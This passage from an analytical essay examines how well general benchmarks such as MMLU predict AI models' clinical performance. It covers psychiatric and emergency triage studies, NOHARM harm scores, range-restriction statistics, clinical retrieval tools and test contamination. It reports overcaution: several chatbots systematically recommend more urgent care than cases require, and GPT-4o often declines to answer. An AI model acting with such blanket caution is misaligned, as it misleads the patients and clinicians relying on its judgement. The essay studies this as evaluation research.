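*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested only judgments of urgency, using 112 cases compared with MENTAT's 25 or so triage questions. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, and a psychiatrist checked each one. Each of four urgency levels had 28 cases: routine care, assessment within a week (intermediate), assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and immediate emergency care. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each case into a long message from the patient or someone close to them that included every fact needed to judge the urgency. The 15 chatbots then chose one of the four levels.

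| Chatbot | Accuracy (%) | Emergencies missed | Intermediate cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 71.8 | 1 of 26 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9 | 1 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| Grok-3 | 65.0 | 2 of 25 | 13 of 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.5 | 2 of 28 | 10 of 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.8 | 1 of 28 | 8 of 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.1 | 0 of 28 | 9 of 28 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 51.8 | 6 of 28 | 4 of 28 |
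| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.1 | 0 of 28 | 4 of 28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.1 | 8 of 28 | 4 of 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4 | 2 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| GPT-5 | 45.5 | 0 of 28 | 2 of 28 |
| Mistral Large | 43.8 | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.9 | 0 of 28 | 2 of 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9 | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

Chance can't explain most of this spread. The accuracies have a standard deviation of about 10 points and a typical standard error of about 4, so their reliability is roughly 1 − 4²/10² = 0.84, and a good predictor could reach a correlation of about 0.92 with them. When GPT-5.4 rewrote all the messages, the accuracies of the 13 chatbots still available correlated at 0.957 with the original ones. That correlation measures stability across wordings, but new cases could change the order more.

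Weilnhammer and colleagues did not compare their results with a general benchmark, but the ranking clearly differs from the models' general standing. GPT-5.4 came near the bottom, behind much older models such as Grok-3, on cases that it had written itself. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest MMLU-Pro score in early 2026, came second. In the study's four pairs of older and newer models from the same line, the newer model was 25 points better for Gemini Pro and about 7 better for Grok, but about 3 points worse for GPT-5 and 5 worse for Claude Sonnet.

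The chatbots differ in accuracy mostly because some are more cautious than others. Of the 786 wrong answers, 763 recommended more urgent care than the case required. GPT-4o never missed an emergency, but it got every intermediate case wrong because it always recommended more urgent care. A chatbot that consistently errs in this way can still put patients in nearly the right order of urgency. The researchers compared the order implied by each chatbot's answers with the correct order. Kendall's tau was between 0.79 and 0.87 for all 15 chatbots, although their accuracies ranged from 42% to 72%.

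The team then tried to correct for the chatbots' caution. For each chatbot, they found the best rule for converting its answers, such as reading every "within 48 hours" as "within a week", and applied that rule to its answers to the rewritten messages. Average accuracy rose from 51.4% to 68.2%, and no chatbot recognised fewer emergencies. The rewritten messages described the same cases, so the correction might work less well on new patients.

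If MMLU measures the ability to tell urgent cases from less urgent ones, it can predict little here, because all 15 chatbots do that about equally well. MMLU scores don't show how urgent a case must seem before a chatbot chooses two days over a week. That threshold matters to a department, but the department can also adjust it. The choice of model then depends on which mistakes the department can tolerate. Qwen3-235B was more accurate overall than GPT-5.4, but it missed eight of the 28 emergencies, while GPT-5.4 missed none.

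The clinicians' own judgements limit what these results can show. Fifty clinicians rated the cases, and two clinicians rating the same case agreed 63% of the time, compared with 58% for a clinician and a chatbot. Only one of the 50 was recorded as a psychiatrist, and for most the specialty was unknown. But Grok-4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stay at the top and GPT-5.4 comes last when the chatbots are scored against the clinicians' ratings instead of the intended levels.

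### Medical training

A specialist department may be tempted by a model with extra medical training. MMedS-Llama-3-8B is one example, which its developers trained on a large collection of clinical tasks, some from the web and some written by language models. According to Lamparth and colleagues, it does well on exams such as MedQA. On MENTAT it scored lower than Llama 3.1 8B, the general model they compare it with, on all five tasks:

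| Task | MMedS-Llama-3-8B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 74 | 78 |
| Treatment | 69 | 83 |
| Monitoring | 57 | 60 |
| Triage | 42 | 50 |
| Documentation | 33 | 37 |
| All questions | 58 | 65 |

The overall gap of 7 points has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the training may not have done any harm. But the model's exam results did not carry over to psychiatry. MentaLLaMA, a model trained on mental health text, scored 39% overall, the same as Llama 2 7B. MedGemma, Google's medical version of Gemma 3, scored 69%, against 71% for Gemma 3 at the same size.

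On BRIDGE, too, the medical model UltraMedical did worse than the general model it was built from. In such pairs, the model that is worse at clinical tasks could have the higher exam score, even if exam scores ranked general models correctly.

Medical training does sometimes work, though. In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) had medical experts grade, step by step, the reasoning of 12 models on 500 hard questions. The medical model MedGemma came first with a score of 0.759, ahead of OpenAI's o3, but another medical model, Med42-70B, came last with 0.453. The best model depended on the subject. MedGemma led on diagnosis and discharge, DeepSeek-R1 on treatment, and the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1 on drugs and prognosis. Knowing that a model is medical is therefore a poor substitute for results on the department's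 own kind of work.

### Emergency medicine, gastroenterology and rheumatology

The largest test in a single specialty, *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, compared the decisions of seven models with those of 25 emergency physicians on 39,375 real patient cases at a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. The physicians had used the Emergency Severity Index, which has five levels from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

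The study measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa. This compares the observed disagreement with the amount expected by chance, and weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two levels:

κ = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / weighted disagreement expected by chance)

In the kappa score, an answer two levels off is penalised four times as much as an answer one level off. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with a kappa of about 0.47, and chose the physician's exact level in 61.7% of cases. GPT-5 Instant did poorly on every measure, although it is newer than Claude Sonnet 4.

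With so many patients, the margin of error on an accuracy of 61.7% is about half a percentage point, so chance can't explain a large gap between models. As in the psychiatric test, Claude Sonnet 4 did better than its age would suggest and a GPT-5 model did worse. Caution may again partly explain this. The physicians' levels are also an imperfect standard, since one physician usually chose the level and asked a senior colleague only when unsure.

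In gastroenterology, the ranking of models changes from one task to the next. *GastroGPT* (Simsek, Ucdal and colleagues, 2025) compared three general models with the team's own specialist model on ten simulated cases. Thirteen gastroenterologists rated the answers out of 10 without being told which model had written each one.

| Task | GPT-4 | Bard | Claude | GastroGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 5.2 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 8.1 |
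| Asking for further history | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| Proposing management | 6.5 | 7.7 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Planning follow-up | 5.8 | 4.3 | 7.8 | 7.5 |

GPT-4, generally regarded as the strongest model of 2023, came last overall among the three general models. Bard was the best of the three at proposing management and the worst at planning follow-up, so no single ranking, whether from MMLU or a gastroenterology exam, could have predicted the models' order on both tasks. The raters agreed closely, but there were only ten cases, and a different ten might have produced a different order.

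GastroGPT's large lead deserves some scepticism because the same team built the model and designed the test. Its biggest advantage was in asking for further history, a function built into the product. The three general models scored almost the same as one another on that task, which suggests that they may have misinterpreted the prompt. Exam questions supply the history, so they don't test the ability to ask for it.

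Data from a rheumatology study can be used to test whether specialist questions predict performance on clinical scenarios better than general ones do. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language models in rheumatology and clinical immunology*, gave 11 models 2,829 practice questions for the Chinese specialist exam. Of these, 517 test basic medical science, 570 test immunology and 44 present clinical scenarios, in which the model must interpret results or choose a treatment. Because the scenarios are also multiple-choice, the test would only show how well scores on some exam questions predict scores on others.

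In the published scores, the rank correlation with the clinical scenarios is 0.73 for basic medical science and 0.84 for immunology. Specialist questions seem to predict performance on the scenarios better, but the difference is too small to establish with 11 models. Much of it comes from GPT-4.1, which came eighth in basic science and tied for first on the scenarios.

Both correlations also depend on two Gemma models that were far behind the rest in basic science and immunology. Without them, the correlation with the scenarios falls to 0.50 for basic science and 0.71 for immunology. The other nine models all scored between 73% and 84% on the 44 scenarios. Each score has a standard error of about six points, so the ranking of these nine models is uncertain.

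## Whether the relation holds among the strongest models

A hospital choosing a model in late 2026 will probably shortlist three or four frontier models, all with MMLU scores at or above the human baseline. Kim and Yoon's average correlation of 0.52 for MMLU may be a poor guide to that choice, because it comes from studies that often compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4.

Both sides of the argument could accept that a broad score is useful for screening out weak models but not for choosing among strong ones. Suppose that scores on a benchmark and a clinical task correlate at 0.6 and that both sets of scores follow a bell curve. A model in the top quarter on the benchmark then has about an 81% chance of being in the better half on the clinical task, compared with 19% for a model in the bottom quarter. A hospital could use the benchmark to shortlist models but would still have to choose among them.

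Several results described so far fit this view. In *Medmarks*, the rankings on checkable and open-ended tasks agreed fairly well across twelve models but not among the best eight. In the rheumatology study, the correlations were lower without the two weakest models. But two statistical effects, saturation and range restriction, would produce this pattern even if exams measured exactly the right ability.

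### Saturation

As a test saturates, equal gains in ability produce smaller and smaller gains in score. Test designers often describe this with a logistic curve, in which a model of ability θ gets a share 1 / (1 + e^−θ) of the questions right:

| Ability (θ) | Score (%) | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | |
| 1 | 73.1 | 23.1 |
| 2 | 88.1 | 15.0 |
| 3 | 95.3 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 98.2 | 2.9 |

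The compression doesn't change the models' true order, but it can weaken a rank correlation because scores contain error. On a test of 500 questions, the gap between the first two models is nearly eight times its standard error, while the gap between the last two is only 2.6 times. Models closer together than the last two will often swap places by chance.

MMLU has so many questions that the standard error at a score of 90% is only about a quarter of a point. Prompt wording and flawed questions have larger effects on scores, so one frontier model may lead another by a point because of the prompt, or because it happened to match errors in the answer key.

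### Range restriction

Range restriction lowers a correlation even when both tests are free of error. If a benchmark correlates with a clinical task at r = 0.60 across a full set of models, a straight line fitted to the benchmark scores accounts for 0.36 of the variance in clinical scores. The other 0.64 comes from things the benchmark doesn't measure. If the strongest models' benchmark scores are spread a quarter as widely, the part the benchmark accounts for shrinks to 0.36 / 16 = 0.0225, because variance depends on the square of the spread. The rest is still 0.64. Among the strongest models, the benchmark therefore accounts for 0.0225 / 0.6625, or 3.4%, of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.18.

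In general, if u is the spread of scores in the narrower group divided by the spread in the full group, the new correlation is

r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

The first column of results below starts from 0.87, the linear correlation between MMLU and the Swedish doctors' exam:

| u | r = 0.87 becomes | r = 0.60 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

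A u of 0.25 is realistic for MMLU. The seven models with scores on both MMLU and MENTAT range from 68.4% to 91.8% on MMLU, and the top four range from 86.8% to 91.8%, which gives a u of about 0.27. With a correlation of 0.18, the model with the higher benchmark score is better at the clinical task in about 56% of pairs, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

The formula applies when the same straight line fits strong and weak models, with the same scatter around it. In that case, a five-point lead on the benchmark predicts as large a clinical advantage among strong models as among weak ones, but strong models rarely lead one another by five points.

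The *Medmarks* results allow a rough check of whether range restriction explains the weaker correlation among the strongest models. On the checkable tasks, the standard deviation of scores among the best eight models is 0.52 times that among all twelve (u = 0.52), so range restriction alone should lower the linear correlation from 0.63 to about 0.39. The observed correlation among the eight is −0.15, but with so few models the 95% interval runs from −0.77 to 0.62, which includes 0.39.

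### How NOHARM measures harm

The best evidence about the strongest models comes from NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine), a benchmark of medical advice. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (*First, do NOHARM*, 2025), a separate team from BRIDGE's, built it from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist replies after reading the record, without seeing the patient.

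The team started with 16,399 consultations and kept the 4,356 that were recent and had a specialist's reply. Three doctors picked 149 candidates, and specialists reviewed these and rejected any that one of them thought unsuitable. The final set has 100 cases, ten each from allergy, cardiology, dermatology, endocrinology, gastroenterology, haematology, infectious diseases, nephrology, neurology and pulmonology. The reviewers made small changes to 61% of cases to add missing details or remove advice that reflected one hospital's habits. Otherwise the cases keep the gaps and distractions of the originals.

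The team asked eight language models for good and bad recommendations in each case, to build a list of what a doctor might do. They merged the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 distinct actions, such as ordering a particular blood test or starting a drug at a stated dose. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, then rated every action from 1 to 9 by how far its benefit outweighs its harm. For actions that were clearly appropriate or clearly inappropriate, the three ratings were within two points of each other 95.5% of the time.

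A model reads the case and writes its advice without seeing the list. It commits a harm of commission if it recommends a harmful action, such as opioids for a simple urinary infection, and a harm of omission if it fails to recommend one the patient needs, such as a critical test. The doctors' ratings determine whether each error is mild, moderate or severe, and an error counts as severe only if all three raters agreed.

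In the version from December 2025, the main measure was Safety. A mild error costs 1 point, a moderate error 5 and a severe error 25, and the total for a case can't exceed 25:

Safety for one case = 1 − min(25, total points) / 25

A model that makes two moderate errors and three mild ones loses 13 points, so its Safety for that case is 1 − 13/25 = 0.48. A single severe error reduces Safety to zero. The team also measured Completeness, or how reliably a model recommends the most important actions, and Restraint, the share of its recommendations that are clearly appropriate rather than of uncertain value.

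By mid-2026 Wu and colleagues had added 1,000 variants of the 100 cases, in which doctors changed details that should not affect the advice. They had also run a randomised study of 101 physicians working with and without AI. Their main measure was now an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of recommended actions that are right) with recall (the share of right actions that the model recommends). Their score gives more weight to errors that could do more harm. A precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.50 give an F1 of 2 × 0.80 × 0.50 / (0.80 + 0.50) = 0.62.

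The tested systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

### Correlations with other benchmarks

The December 2025 version covered 31 models, all but one released in the previous year. Safety correlated with GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, at 0.61, and with LMArena, the voting leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena, at 0.64. Restraint correlated with MedQA at 0.51, and Completeness did not correlate significantly with any of the benchmarks. The benchmarks did not include MMLU, so the NOHARM results are only indirect evidence about its predictive value.

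Wu and colleagues concluded that general benchmarks "do not reliably predict" safety, but the correlation of 0.61 between GPQA-Diamond and safety is about as strong as the 0.59 that Kim and Yoon found between MedQA and clinical results. Even if all 31 models had a GPQA-Diamond score, the 95% interval around 0.61 would run from 0.33 to 0.79.

MedQA scores correlate with Restraint, but more Restraint didn't always make a model safer. Safety was highest at moderate levels of Restraint and lower on either side. OpenAI's o3 mini had the highest Restraint, at 70.1%, and OpenAI's models as a group were less safe and less complete than the others. They made few doubtful recommendations but left out more of what patients needed.

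These tendencies also depended on the prompt. Prompts that made GPT-5 less restrained made it safer, but the same kind of change made Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already less restrained, less safe. As with the cautious chatbots in psychiatric triage, part of the clinical score depends on how restrained the model is set to be, which a hospital can change and exam scores would not measure.

In mid-2026, a version with 28 models in its main analysis reported that safety tracked other benchmarks overall but "decoupled at the frontier". The figures behind that phrase are values of R², the share of variance explained, and each is the median over several benchmarks:

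| NOHARM measure | R², all models | R², top half |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Severe errors | 0.53 | 0.09 |

An R² of 0.62 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.79, and an R² of 0.20 to one of about 0.45. For severe errors, the correlation falls from about 0.73 to 0.30 in absolute value.

The overall correlations look stronger than in December, but they don't show that benchmarks have become better predictors. The team had changed the measures, added the variants, and tested some earlier generations of models to track progress. Including those earlier models widened the range tested, which raises a correlation.

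### Decoupling or range restriction

Someone who trusts broad benchmarks can reply that range restriction would produce these R² values, since selecting the top half of any group narrows its range. Wu and colleagues mention range restriction in their extended data.

If scores follow a bell curve, the spread in the top half is 0.60 times the spread in the whole group. By the range restriction formula, that would reduce an R² of 0.62 to 0.37 and an R² of 0.53 to 0.29. The observed values, 0.20 and 0.09, are lower, so on this assumption range restriction explains only part of the fall.

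But benchmark scores seldom follow a bell curve. Saturation bunches the best models' scores near the top, while weak models score far lower. Range restriction would explain the whole fall in R² if u were about 0.39 for F1 and 0.30 for severe errors. Among the seven models with both MMLU and MENTAT scores, u was 0.27, which would have reduced the two R² values even further, to about 0.11 and 0.08. So range restriction could account for the whole fall if scores on the benchmarks used with NOHARM were as compressed at the top as MMLU scores were in that small group.

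The top half is also a small sample. If it contained 14 of the 28 models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.30 would run from −0.27 to 0.72. That interval includes both zero and the 0.54 that range restriction alone would produce if scores followed a bell curve. Two unrelated sets of 14 scores would have an R² of about 0.08 on average, so an R² of 0.09 is no evidence of a relation. Taking the median over several benchmarks helps little, because every value comes from the same few models.

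Severe errors may have the lower R² because good models rarely make them, which makes differences between those models hard to measure. If a model's true severe error rate is 3%, the standard error of its measured rate is 1.7 percentage points with 100 independent cases and 0.5 with 1,100. The standard error for NOHARM lies between these figures, because each case and its ten variants describe much the same patient. If it were 1.7 points, a test would often fail to distinguish a model with a 3% rate from one with a 5% rate.

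Whichever explanation is right, the benchmark is a weak guide for a hospital choosing a model today. If the cause is range restriction, a harder benchmark that spreads out the best models' scores would predict their safety again. But if the relation really doesn't hold among the strongest models, a harder exam won't help, and models may keep improving on exams without giving safer medical advice.

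Three comparisons could tell the two explanations apart, and all of them could start from scores that researchers already have.

One way to tell range restriction from a breakdown in the relation is to compare slopes, because a narrow range of benchmark scores lowers a correlation but not a slope. Suppose that, across all models, each extra point on a benchmark goes with half a point more on NOHARM's F1 score. If the range is merely restricted, the slope is still half a point among the best models. If the relation has broken down, the slope is flatter there, or the models scatter more widely around the line.

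Another check is to take a group of weaker models whose benchmark scores are as close together as those of the top half. If range restriction alone explains the low correlation in the top half, the correlation should be just as low in the weaker group. If it is much higher there, something besides range restriction is lowering the correlation among the strongest models.

The remaining comparison could be between benchmarks that still separate the best models and those that don't. By mid-2026, MedQA was saturating in the NOHARM data. Because of range restriction, the benchmarks with the widest spread among the top models should keep the highest correlations with safety. A median over all the benchmarks hides any such pattern.

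A study needs about 46 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.40, and about 230 to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.18. Far fewer than 230 frontier models exist at any one time, so testing more models is less practical than improving the tests. Clinical tests with more independent cases and exams on which the strongest models score further below the maximum would also achieve more.

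On current evidence, range restriction is enough to explain the result, but it hasn't been shown to be the cause. Either way, broad benchmarks are still useful for screening, because they also separate weak models from strong ones on safety (overall R² values of 0.62 and 0.53).

### General models and clinical retrieval tools

The choice among the strongest systems is often between different kinds of product. A hospital may compare a general frontier model with a clinical retrieval tool such as OpenEvidence. Two large comparisons from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about which is better.

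In NOHARM, the four clinical retrieval tools had the lowest rates of severe error and, as a group, beat the four best general models. The differences among the four tools were not significant. Fortune (2026) reports that Doximity Ask came first in a field that included OpenEvidence, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, but its lead over the other clinical tools could be due to chance.

The *Nature Medicine* study, by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin, found the reverse. It tested OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI against three general models on 500 MedQA questions and 500 items from HealthBench. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores:

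| System | MedQA (%) | HealthBench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 |

Nine of the ten pairs of models rank in the same order on MedQA and HealthBench, for a rank correlation of 0.9. But the size of a gap on MedQA is a poor predictor of its size on HealthBench. Claude Opus 4.6 answered only three more MedQA questions correctly than OpenEvidence did (451 against 448), a difference that could easily be due to chance. On HealthBench, Claude Opus 4.6 led by more than 14 points.

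Peer reviewers objected that general models may have learned the answers to both tests during training (Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). Oermann's team therefore added 100 real questions that doctors had asked a language model. Three doctors from a panel of 12 marked each answer without knowing which system had written it. The general models again did better than the clinical tools, which did about as well as the AI summaries in Google Search.

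OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and accused the researchers of not disclosing a conflict of interest. Oermann replied that the team had disclosed its interests as the journal requires. UpToDate's makers criticised the small sample and the lack of a rigorous clinical standard. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, found the real questions the most compelling part. But she told Spichak that this kind of marking favours general models because they are more fluent and conversational.

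A third comparison strongly favoured OpenEvidence. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 American doctors compare pairs of answers to 620 questions that other doctors had typed into OpenEvidence. The doctors judged questions from their own specialty and didn't know which system had written which answer. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost (−1.5 and −2.1 points), and GPT-5.5 lost far more often than it won (−21.1 points).

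OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the doctors, although the researchers had no affiliation with the company and planned the analysis in advance. The company emailed 12,000 doctors, and only 149 completed the survey. OpenEvidence still led among doctors who had no account with it, but by a smaller margin.

| | *Nature Medicine* study | Feng and colleagues | NOHARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the real cases or questions | doctors' use of ChatGPT | doctors' use of OpenEvidence | primary care doctors' letters to specialists |
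| Marking | doctors scored each answer separately | specialists compared two answers | list of actions that doctors had rated for harm |
| Better group | general models | OpenEvidence | clinical retrieval tools |

### Why the comparisons disagree

Differences in the products tested can't fully explain the studies' differing results, because all three studies included OpenEvidence and at least two included Gemini 3.1 Pro. NOHARM didn't compare the clinical tools with weaker general models either, since some of the general models it tested were newer than those in the *Nature Medicine* study. OpenEvidence may have improved between studies, but people outside the company can't easily check because it doesn't publish version numbers.

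Prompts explain some of the difference between the general models and the clinical tools. When Wu and colleagues used prompts that encouraged complete advice, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse, but the clinical tools still performed better as a group.

The way testers accessed the products may also have affected scores. In an exploratory check by the NOHARM team, clinical products scored lower when people entered the cases by hand than when a program queried the products directly, though the two tests took place on different dates. Feng's team used direct access so that answers would not lose text or formatting in copying. OpenEvidence says it had refused Oermann's team such access for another project. If Oermann's team therefore used the website, OpenEvidence's answers may have looked worse than they would have in the other two studies.

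Doctors may ask ChatGPT and OpenEvidence different kinds of question, so the source of a study's questions could favour one side. General models did better in the study that used questions from ChatGPT, and clinical tools did better in the one that used questions from OpenEvidence. Clinical tools also did better in NOHARM, which is the most neutral of the three in this respect. Its cases came from neither product, and its list of possible actions came from eight general language models, which would, if anything, have favoured general models.

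The most important difference between the studies is probably how they marked answers. The clearest evidence is that two of them drew questions from HealthBench and reached opposite results. In the *Nature Medicine* study, a panel of language models marked the answers, and OpenEvidence scored 62.6, at least 14 points below every general model. Feng and colleagues had specialists compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence won on accuracy 14.1 percentage points more often than it lost.

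Using language models instead of doctors as judges does not fully explain that reversal. When Feng's team gave language models the same pairs of answers to the OpenEvidence questions, the models usually agreed with the doctors on which system was best, though they often ranked the others differently. Marking an answer on its own against fixed criteria seems to reward different qualities from choosing between two answers. Length also affected the doctors' choices. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, and every system won on accuracy more often than it lost when its answer was longer.

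NOHARM scores depend heavily on whether the advice includes everything the patient needs, and clear writing earns no extra credit. A tool that looks up a guideline may be more likely to list every recommended test, which would help its NOHARM score but could make its answers less pleasant to read.

MedQA scores predicted the winners in the *Nature Medicine* study. If the two clinical tools' low MedQA scores are typical of such products, MedQA would have predicted the wrong winners in NOHARM. Confirming this would require running the same versions of the same systems on both tests. MMLU is even less useful for choosing between a general model and a clinical tool, because it measures a language model without the search and instructions that a product adds. The companies also don't disclose which language models their tools use, so a hospital may not know which model's MMLU score to look up.

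## Why a model that knows the answer can still fail the task

A model that can explain how empagliflozin causes ketoacidosis at near-normal glucose may still tell the patient who wrote to the diabetes clinic that she can wait until Thursday. It may recognise the answer only when an exam lists it among four options, or give too much weight to her reassuring glucose reading. It may also withhold advice from a patient that it would give a doctor. Even if the model gives good advice, the patient may not follow it.

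All these problems make clinical scores lower than exam scores. As with the invented models P, Q and R, the drop changes which model a hospital should choose only if it is larger for some models than others.

### Clues in the options

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how much models depend on seeing the right answer among the options. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the right option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. A model that works out the answer from the case should find it missing from the options and choose the replacement.

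| Model | Original questions right (of 68) | Altered questions right (of 68) | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 38 |

Average accuracy fell from 89% on the original questions to 62.5% on the altered ones, but the models' ranking changed little (rank correlation 0.81). GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B came last on both versions. The gap between the best and worst models grew from 10 questions to 28, and DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had tied on the original questions, finished 17 apart. The two models whose scores fell least, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, are the two that reason at length before answering.

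No doctors took the altered test, so it isn't clear how low 62.5% is. People who have sat many exams learn to distrust "none of the above", and a model trained on exam material may also be biased against choosing it. In that case, some of the drop reflects exam technique rather than a gap in medical reasoning.

In *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on MMLU's professional medicine questions, MedQA and two harder sets. They took questions the models had answered correctly and shuffled the options, rephrased the question, or removed the right answer. Five large models still answered most of these questions correctly after the options were shuffled, but three small ones often did not. The small models did better when the team asked for the same knowledge in a different form. Wen and colleagues conclude that the small models had the knowledge but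 were repeating a memorised answer instead of using it.

When none of the listed options was right, every model still often chose one. Most models responded correctly less than 40% of the time when the prompt said there might be no right answer but did not list that as an option. This suggests models may do poorly on any clinical task in which a form or menu leaves out the right choice.

Across models and benchmarks, however, answers were more stable where the original score was higher. Correcting for clues would therefore tend to widen the gap between strong and weak models instead of reversing it. Exam scores probably overstate the ability of small models most, which matters to a hospital considering one that it could run on its own computers.

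Irrelevant changes also affect models on tasks that aren't multiple-choice. Wu and colleagues found that every model did worse on NOHARM's altered cases than on the originals, though scores fell less for the clinical retrieval tools than for the general models. Such a difference can change how the two kinds of product rank against each other, which MMLU scores would not predict.

### Missing pictures

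Some questions contain enough clues for a model to answer them without the evidence they are meant to test. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025; later version in *Nature Medicine*, June 2026), Gu, Fu and colleagues gave models questions from two medical journals, *NEJM* and *JAMA*, with and without their pictures, such as X-rays and photographs of skin. Without the pictures, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the *NEJM* questions but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the *JAMA* ones, many of which seem answerable from the text.

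The team also picked out 175 *NEJM* questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. Without the pictures, GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini scored between 34% and 38%, compared with 20% for guessing. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with options from other questions, the same models scored between 17% and 20%, so their advantage over guessing had depended on the original set of options.

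GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the 175 questions because it usually declined to answer. A radiologist sent a request with no scan attached would also decline, but doing so gave GPT-4o the lowest score of the five models. On the full set of 743 *NEJM* questions, the only change in the models' order was that o4-mini moved just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Refusals were the main reason the order could have changed more, since GPT-4o lost 30 points while the four stronger models lost between 9 and 15, but GPT-4o was already behind those four.

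MMLU has no pictures, so these results apply to it only by analogy. They show how a model can get the right answer from clues other than the medical evidence, and they suggest that most strong models exploit such clues to a similar extent.

### Memorised questions

A model can also answer a question without the evidence if that question, or a close copy of it, was in its training data. Researchers call this contamination. MMLU is especially exposed to it because its questions came from free online sources and anyone can download the test.

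A short calculation shows when contamination changes the order. Let a be a model's accuracy on new questions and m the share of the test that it has memorised. Its score is then

score = m + (1 − m)a

If two models have true accuracies of 80% and 85%, and each has memorised 30% of the test, they score 86% and 89.5%. Both scores are too high and the gap has shrunk, but the better model still leads. If only the weaker model has memorised 30%, it scores 86% and beats the other model's uncontaminated 85%. Contamination can therefore lead a buyer to rank models wrongly when developers differ in how much of the test got into their training data, which they seldom disclose.

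Gu's team replaced the picture in each of 40 questions with one that made a different option correct, and left the text unchanged. A model that had memorised the original answers would now get these questions wrong.

| Model | Original picture (%) | New picture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8 | 47.5 |
| o3 | 76.7 | 52.5 |
| o4-mini | 71.7 | 37.5 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 41.7 |

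The most striking change is that o4-mini led GPT-4o by 35 points on the original pictures but trailed it by 4 on the new ones. Memorised answers would produce this pattern, but so would new pictures that are harder to read, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4o's original score was so low that it could not fall much further. The rank correlation between the columns is 0.6. With only 40 questions, each score has a standard error of about eight points, so chance could explain the changes among the top three.

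Wu and colleagues could check for contamination more directly because they had published only 30% of NOHARM's cases and kept the rest private. They first deliberately contaminated two models, putting the published cases and answers into one model's prompt and training the other on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the published cases and much lower on the private ones. None of the systems in the main study showed such a gap, and scores on the two sets correlated at 0.95. A hospital can't run this check on MMLU or MedQA alone, because they have no private cases, but it could run it with unpublished cases of its own.

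### How much a new finding should count

Doctors in a clinic learn the facts one at a time and have to decide how far each should change the working diagnosis. Medical schools test this skill with script concordance tests. *Effects of two different instructional formats on scores and reliability* explains that each question describes a patient, proposes a diagnosis and then adds a new finding. The candidate says on a five-point scale whether the finding makes the diagnosis more likely, less likely or neither.

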